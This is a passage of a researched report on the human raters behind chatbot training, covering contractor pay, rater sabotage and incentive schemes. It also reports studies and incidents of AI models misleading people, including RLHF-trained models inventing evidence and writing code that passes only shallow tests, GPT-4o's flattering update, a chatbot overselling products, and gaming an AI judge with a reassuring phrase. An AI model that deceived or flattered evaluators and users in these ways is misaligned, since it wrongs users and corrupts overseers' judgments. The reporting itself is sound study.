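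Project Lily pays much better than Google's rating work. Reported rates exceed $50 an hour, about three times the starting pay of GlobalLogic's general raters, although one reviewer called the job "very rote". High pay gives contractors more to lose if they are caught being careless, but it also gives those who cut corners more reason to hide it, and it does not make the rules any clearer.

OpenAI's statements to Cox mostly concerned privacy. The dashboard does not display usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that looks for and removes personal details. The company acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, especially in short texts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) notes that consumer accounts contribute to training unless the user opts out. Some of the prompts asked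 ChatGPT to keep their contents secret, which suggests that the users did not expect a person to read them. Two users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about human review, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

The more context OpenAI removes to protect users' privacy, the more contractors have to guess what the user meant, which makes their ratings less reliable.

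### Catching contractors who use AI

Contractors on OpenAI's projects can lose their jobs for using AI to do their work. One contractor told Cox that this was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals.

Some contractors review other contractors' work for signs of AI use. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and tasks finished very quickly. They must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and they must not tell the suspected contractor what raised the suspicion. In chat channels, people post doubtful examples and ask whether they are AI. "Usually the answer is yes," one contractor said, but these answers are only opinions and do not show how often the reviewers are right.

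Even fairly good reviewers would accuse many innocent people. To use invented rates, if one contractor in ten uses AI, and reviewers flag 60% of them along with 5% of the honest contractors, then about 43% of the people flagged would be innocent. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for cheats to adapt, as stated in the instructions, but it also makes it harder for honest contractors to answer an accusation than it was for Facebook's moderators, who could argue about a particular post.

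The checks also focus on the writing, though the rating may matter more. A contractor could ask a chatbot which answer is better, click on that one, wait ten minutes and write a clumsy critique by hand, and neither the style nor the speed would reveal it. Checks on speed also give honest contractors who read fast a reason to slow down or leave the task open.

One dismissed contractor told Cox, "I just needed a little boost". For some tasks, a chatbot's help may well have improved the rating. A leading chatbot in 2026 would probably judge an astrophysics answer better than a former teacher who has never studied physics. But using a chatbot to judge style is likely to do harm. OpenAI pays people to notice when ChatGPT sounds like a machine, and a chatbot biased toward that style would keep rating it highly.

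Cox connects the practice with "model collapse", in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse, partly because they lose the rarer material in the original human data. International Business Times rightly adds that the dismissals do not prove this has happened at OpenAI. Model collapse usually refers to models that imitate AI-written text, so it could apply to critiques or sample answers that contractors paste in from a chatbot. Ratings made with a chatbot would instead change which answers the reward model scores highly.

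### What random and malicious ratings can do

The contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst doubted that it mattered much, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

A saboteur of this kind does twice as much damage as someone who clicks at random. If careful raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, a saboteur with the same judgment picks it 20% of the time. With one saboteur in every ten raters, the better answer wins 74% of comparisons, and its lead in the reward model falls from 1.4 points to 1.0. Two random clickers in every ten would have the same effect. The reward model would start to score worse answers higher only if more than half of the raters were saboteurs.

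However, in a method like InstructGPT's, the chatbot improves less if every lead shrinks and the penalty for straying from the earlier version stays the same. Developers can compensate by reducing the penalty, but this also makes it easier for the chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The contractor's reasoning is weaker for a small group. In a team of five specialists who rate all the physics questions, one saboteur lowers the better answer's share to 68% and cuts its lead almost in half. The project's other raters would not offset this because they never see those questions.

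Neither random clicking nor general sabotage teaches a chatbot a particular bad habit. A saboteur picks a rude answer on one task and a false one on the next, so the votes contain little consistent pattern for the reward model to learn. Always clicking the left-hand answer does no more harm than clicking at random if the dashboard shuffles the order.

Shortcuts are more dangerous when many raters take the same one. If three in ten raters always pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, then on pairs where careful raters are evenly divided, the longer answer will win 65% of the time and get a lead of 0.6 points. The chatbot will then learn to write longer answers, even though nobody sabotaged anything and each of these raters may think they are doing the job properly.

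Vendors can catch raters who click at random by including questions with known answers, but if those questions are easy, a rater who judges responses by length will often pass.

### Experiments on answers that persuade raters

Two experiments tested whether a confident style can hide mistakes from raters and whether training then makes the problem worse. They are now mostly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

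Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested the first step in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Crowd workers marked the errors and gave overall scores, and the researchers compared the crowd's error marks with those of experts. The crowd workers underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive answers, and their overall scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Raters choosing a single favourite would therefore tend to favour confident answers, both because they miss some errors and because they give too little weight to the ones they notice.

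This supports the assumption behind the ten-minute example that a false answer can be more attractive than a true one. Hosking and colleagues offered only what they called preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that step directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with ratings.) They used programming problems and questions about long passages of text, both of which have answers a researcher can verify. People judged whether a model's outputs were correct before and after this training. They had three to ten minutes per item, close to the limits that Google's raters described.

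Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators, but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

The models had learned to get past the checks that a hurried person makes. On the reading questions, they learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try, but still failed on harder cases. The researchers had not asked for this, but it was an easier way to earn the reward than solving the problem.

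This study comes closest to showing that weak checking can affect a trained model. Unlike in the Facebook and Google cases, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell better answers from ones that only looked better. They also compared the same model before and after training.

Another limitation is that the experiment does not measure how many persuasive errors a longer deadline would prevent. The people with the time limits judged the models, but the rewards used in training came from stand-ins for human judgment, such as a reward model trained on other people's preferences. The researchers also did not train one model on ratings from hurried people and another on ratings from people with plenty of time. The experiment does show that training on an imperfect judge can produce persuasive errors.

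Google or OpenAI could measure this at modest cost. They could give a random half of their raters 30 minutes per task and the other half 15, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and compare how often each model gives the higher score to an answer that experts know to be false.

The findings also may not apply to current chatbots. A stronger model solves more problems correctly, so there are fewer errors for people to miss. But people now ask chatbots harder questions, and the remaining errors may be impossible to find in ten minutes. Companies also train models on rewards that need no human opinion, such as whether a program works when it is run. This helps with code and mathematics, but much less with questions such as what to write to a brother after a funeral.

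Later work suggests that part of the problem is when the rater judges. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers, for example about which product to buy. Language models played the customers and rated the advice. When these simulated customers gave ratings before learning how the purchase turned out, the chatbot learned to make products sound better than they were. The chatbot was more honest when they first saw a simulated outcome, such as a purchase that lacked the feature the customer needed. Real people who tried both chatbots achieved their goals more often with the more honest one and were more satisfied with it. Project Lily's contractors also rate answers without learning the outcome, such as whether the user called the brother or how the call went.

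## What has been tried to bring operators' judgments closer to users' interests

An obvious remedy is to let users do the rating. Unlike Project Lily's contractors, the user learns how the call to the brother went. Users also know what they wanted, and no pay rule or deadline pushes them towards a particular answer. Chatbot companies already collect such ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

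### Asking users directly

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update was trained partly on clicks on those buttons, and it flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal puts an honest answer 0.3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three new signals favours the flattering answer by 0.12 points. The honest answer still wins if OpenAI adds any one or two of them,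 but loses if it adds all three. (The numbers are invented.)

Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. The company went with the users and later described this as "the wrong call". It promised to treat such doubts as a possible reason to block a release, even when users' ratings look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

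This evidence is stronger than in most of the cases above, because OpenAI confirmed that it had trained on the thumbs ratings and that the model had the fault. But it did not report training an otherwise identical version without those ratings, so how much they contributed is an informed guess.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They searched for exchanges that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. For example, some users asked what to text a romantic interest and seemed to send Claude's wording unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

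In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potentially disempowering ones received an above-average share of thumbs-up. Users who seemed to have acted on Claude's words against their own values gave ratings well below average and often expressed regret ("it wasn't me"). But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still believed it. Asking for ratings later, once people know how things turned out, would therefore help much more with the first group than with the second.

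The finding is limited because only some users rate conversations, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a less directive answer. Some may also want to be told what to do, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

They then tested whether a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, had the same weakness. They used 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the reward model scored highest. If it scored disempowering answers lower, they should have become rarer among the top-scoring answers as it had more to choose from, but their share hardly changed. The reward model sometimes picked a disempowering answer when a better one was available, but it did not favour such answers as strongly as the thumbs ratings would suggest.

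Users can also be careless, and a company cannot dismiss them for it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. Suppose attentive users pick the better model's answer 80% of the time and random clickers 50%, and that half of all users are random clickers. A user who picks it eight times out of ten is then 87% likely to be attentive, while one who picks it five times out of ten is 10% likely to be. However, the developer decides which model is better, so a user with unusual needs who has good reason to prefer the other model would look like a random clicker and lose influence.

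### Checking paid raters

A company that keeps paid raters can check their work and tie their pay to the result. The usual check is to have an expert redo some of it, as Facebook's auditors did with moderators' decisions. This is inefficient when people can reasonably disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with the expert is

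1/2 + cη/2

where c measures how closely the two would agree if the rater were always careful. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a c of 0.46 if they were all careful. A rater who is careful on only four comparisons in five would agree with the expert 68% of the time. To tell these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error either way, the expert would have to redo more than 1,000 comparisons, about a week's work in the paper's example. The paper's own estimate, which assumes the best possible test, is 100 to 500 checks on three of four real datasets. It points out that a company able to pay experts for so much checking could have them do the rating instead.

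The paper suggests showing raters some comparisons twice. If a careful rater repeats the same choice 95% of the time, a rater who is careful on only four in five comparisons repeats it 86% of the time, and a little over 100 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two apart. However, a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass this test easily.

Hidden test questions with known answers can catch a rater who simply picks the longer answer, provided the longer answer is sometimes wrong. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that these questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 raters, some test questions were ordinary comparisons with an obvious winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Failing an ordinary-looking question was a better sign of poor work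 elsewhere than failing to follow an instruction.

The paper chooses the questions on which an existing reward model is most certain, and suggests that experts then filter them. Without this filter, raters would earn their bonus by agreeing with that model even where it was confidently wrong.

The form of the bonus also matters. Under a pass-or-fail bonus, a rater who knows that the company will check many answers can predict the result fairly well and ease off until the work is just good enough to pass. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of answers checked. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by a little over half with the first kind of bonus and by three-quarters with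 the second. Facebook's 95% accuracy target was pass-or-fail.

### Paying for agreement that carries information

Many questions have no known answer, so companies often reward raters for agreeing with one another. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this encourages people to report the majority answer too often. A scheme called the Peer Truth Serum corrects for this by paying more for agreement on rare answers. If a fraction R of all reports give a certain answer, two raters who agree on it each earn 1/R.

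Suppose raters mark whether a chatbot's reply is condescending, and honest raters answer yes 10% of the time. When one rater notices condescension, a second notices it only 40% of the time. The table gives a rater's expected pay in cents if the second rater is honest.

| What the rater noticed | What the rater reports | Chance of a match | 1 cent per match | Peer Truth Serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
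| Condescension | Condescending | 40% | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Condescension | Fine | 60% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Nothing wrong | Fine | 93% | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Nothing wrong | Condescending | 7% | 0.07 | 0.67 |

When raters are paid the same amount for every answer that matches another rater's, a rater who notices condescension earns more by not reporting it. Under the Peer Truth Serum, raters earn more by answering honestly, whether or not they notice condescension.

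Another method pays a rater for matching a colleague's answer to the same question and deducts pay for matching that colleague's answer to a different question. If the colleague answers "fine" 90% of the time, a rater who always answers "fine" matches 90% of the time on both and earns nothing on average. An honest rater matches 88% of the time on the same question and 82% on a different one, and so earns a small amount on average. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts this method to comparisons, the kind of judgment used to train reward models.

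These schemes assume that raters care about their average pay. A rater who needs a very high score to keep the job may prefer to gamble. In the example, an honest rater has a 4% chance of the top payment on each question, while one who always reports "condescending" has a 10% chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for schemes in which honest reporting gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) proved that a simple scheme for rankings has this property under a broad class of statistical models. The scheme pays raters according to how many pairs of items they and a colleague put in the same order. The tests used simulated data and an existing dataset of people's sushi preferences, so they do not show how paid raters would respond.

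*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that methods designed to stop raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences can reduce the quality of the final model.

A more basic problem is that a rater can report honestly on the wrong thing. Suppose all but one of the raters are short of time and judge answers by length, so they agree with each other 95% of the time. The other rater checks the facts and agrees with them 60% of the time. If answers to unrelated questions match half the time, the scheme with deductions subtracts 50 points per 100 questions. That leaves the hurried raters with 45 points and the careful one with 10, even though checking facts takes far more work. No payment based only on colleagues' reports can fix this unless enough of the colleagues check facts too.

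### What raters believe about their work

Most raters will never read the formula that sets their pay, so the wording of an offer may matter as much as the mathematics. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, asked 1,135 crowd workers to label the emotions in ten tweets each. The researchers paid each worker 50 cents and offered everyone the same 10-cent bonus, but described its conditions in six ways. On difficult tweets, such as sarcastic ones, workers agreed with one another most when told that the bonus required answers that "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel". On easy tweets, the wording made no significant difference.

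The result is encouraging because changing a sentence costs nothing. But the researchers measured success by agreement between workers and by how often each worker chose one of the group's most popular labels. They did not ask the people who wrote the tweets what they had felt. The wording may have led workers to read more carefully, or just to think harder about what other workers would choose.

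Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, had a firmer standard for quality because they knew how many cells were in the images they asked 2,471 crowd workers to label. They told one group that it was marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. A second group was told only that it was marking "objects of interest", and a third was told the same but also that its labels would be thrown away. The third group labelled about as many images as the second but found about 7% fewer of the cells. The first group was the most likely to start the task and labelled more images, but the quality of its labels was not clearly better.

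This is relevant to the contractor who doubted that choosing answers at random mattered. People who think their work is useless may do the same amount of it but less well, so a count of finished tasks would not reveal the problem. However, the experiment used a short, one-off job and told people outright that their labels would be discarded, which is much stronger than leaving them to suspect it. A company could still cheaply test whether raters take more care after seeing how their earlier ratings changed the chatbot.

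### Keeping disagreement in the data

Even with better incentives, honest raters can disagree, and someone must decide whose view should count. Companies often combine several labels by majority vote, which discards the minority's view. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a classifier that instead predicts how each labeller would judge a new item. A designer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance that half its members be women, and the system combines the predicted votes of labellers who fit that description.

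Suppose 10% of labellers belong to a group that a comment insults, and 80% of that group and 30% of the other labellers would call the comment toxic. Overall, 35% of labellers would call it toxic, so a majority vote leaves it up. On a jury where the insulted group has half the seats, the expected share is 55%, and the comment comes down.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation as the original dataset did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. The juries changed the decision on 14% of comments. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard classifier, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with the classifier's 1.05.

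The method makes explicit a choice that majority voting hides, but somebody still has to make it. The researchers did not test whether community members preferred the new decisions. A jury also cannot correct for a pay rule that affected every labeller, because every possible juror's predicted vote would reflect it.

Quality control can remove disagreement from the data before a model is trained on it. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of finding spammers from their answers alone. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers: 19 of 123 people who rated chatbot conversations for safety, and 40 of 207 crowd workers who answered a survey.

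The filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Filters that look for random or unpopular answers miss a spammer who always clicks the most popular one. In the survey data, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

Fleisig and colleagues found that removing fewer than 5% of labellers did the least damage. In the safety data, that means removing at most six people, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain. The finding rests on only two datasets, because few others preserve spammers' answers, and the original identification of spammers may contain errors. Still, it suggests that companies can use test questions to check labellers where the answer is certain, and avoid penalizing unusual answers where it isn't.

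### Replacing raters with written principles

A company can also remove the raters from part of the process. It writes principles for how the chatbot should behave, has an AI model compare pairs of answers against them, and trains a reward model on the AI's choices. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 as "constitutional AI". According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train on material generated from such principles, though human feedback still plays a central role.

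Using an AI judge removes several of the problems described in earlier sections, such as operators hurrying because a supervisor wants higher numbers, arguing with auditors to protect a bonus, or suffering trauma from violent material. If the company changes a rule, it can use the AI to rate all the old comparisons again, which avoids mixing ratings made under different guidelines.

But a single AI judge makes the same mistake every time it meets the same kind of answer, whereas human raters' individual errors partly cancel out. Its tendencies may also come from earlier human ratings. In the test of Anthropic's reward model, the researchers used a Claude model to decide which answers were disempowering. It sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained against that judge could learn to add the phrase without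 changing its advice.

Good principles are also not enough if other parts of the training work against them. OpenAI's written principles, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the other changes outweighed them.

The biggest change when an AI judge replaces paid raters is that the company has more control over which preferences the system learns. Raters' judgments depend on their own taste and whatever their pay encourages, as well as on the company's instructions. When the judge is an AI, the company chooses both the principles and the model that interprets them.

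Outsiders can criticize a published principle much more easily than a vendor's unpublished performance target. OpenAI has said it is exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour and wants to let users choose between several personalities. Such choices would return some control to users, within limits the company sets.

### Disclosure

If companies told users about the operators, users could at least decide what to share and how much to trust a reply. US authorities have acted against companies that hid their human workers, but mainly on behalf of investors.

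Presto sold Presto Voice, an automated system for taking drive-through orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the first version based on Presto's own technology. For every customer order, software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India read it and entered the order, and software read back a confirmation. In a later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

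Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained its reliance on people only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop such violations but imposed no fine because of Presto's poor finances and its cooperation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025).

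Customers were not obviously worse off. In a 2022 internal message, an executive expected that human help could raise accuracy to 95% or more, and most people at a drive-through mainly want the right food. The violations concerned what Presto told investors. The order did not require the company to tell customers who was listening to them, and it did not address how the workers were paid or scored.

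The shopping app Nate is a more serious case for users. It promised to complete their online purchases automatically when they clicked "buy". In April 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against its founder, Albert Saniger, and said the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the automation figures and called them a trade secret. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also used bots for some transactions.

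This arrangement could hurt users without their knowing why. When a natural disaster hit the Philippines in October 2021, purchases piled up, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. A company with a backlog must also decide whose orders go first. A founder trying to impress investors would have a reason to process investors' purchases before ordinary customers', but it is not established that Nate did so.

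The charges include securities fraud, and the alleged victims are the investors who put more than $40 million into the company. Such cases may protect users indirectly, since founders who risk prosecution have a reason to describe their products honestly. But a private company that raised no money on false claims could hide its operators from users without committing securities fraud.

Newer AI disclosure laws mostly address the opposite deception, software posing as a person. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. California bans using undisclosed bots to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. Since January 2026 it has also required companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if a reasonable user might take them for human.

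None of these rules plainly requires a company to reveal that a person is writing the AI's replies. General laws against misleading advertising might require it if the company claims its service is fully automated. European data protection law requires companies to tell people what kinds of recipients get their personal data, which should include an outside vendor. But a company can comply with a line in its privacy policy that most users won't notice.

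California comes closest to requiring disclosure about the labels themselves. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels in it. A reader might learn from the summary that a chatbot was trained on helpfulness ratings, but not that the raters had ten minutes for each task.
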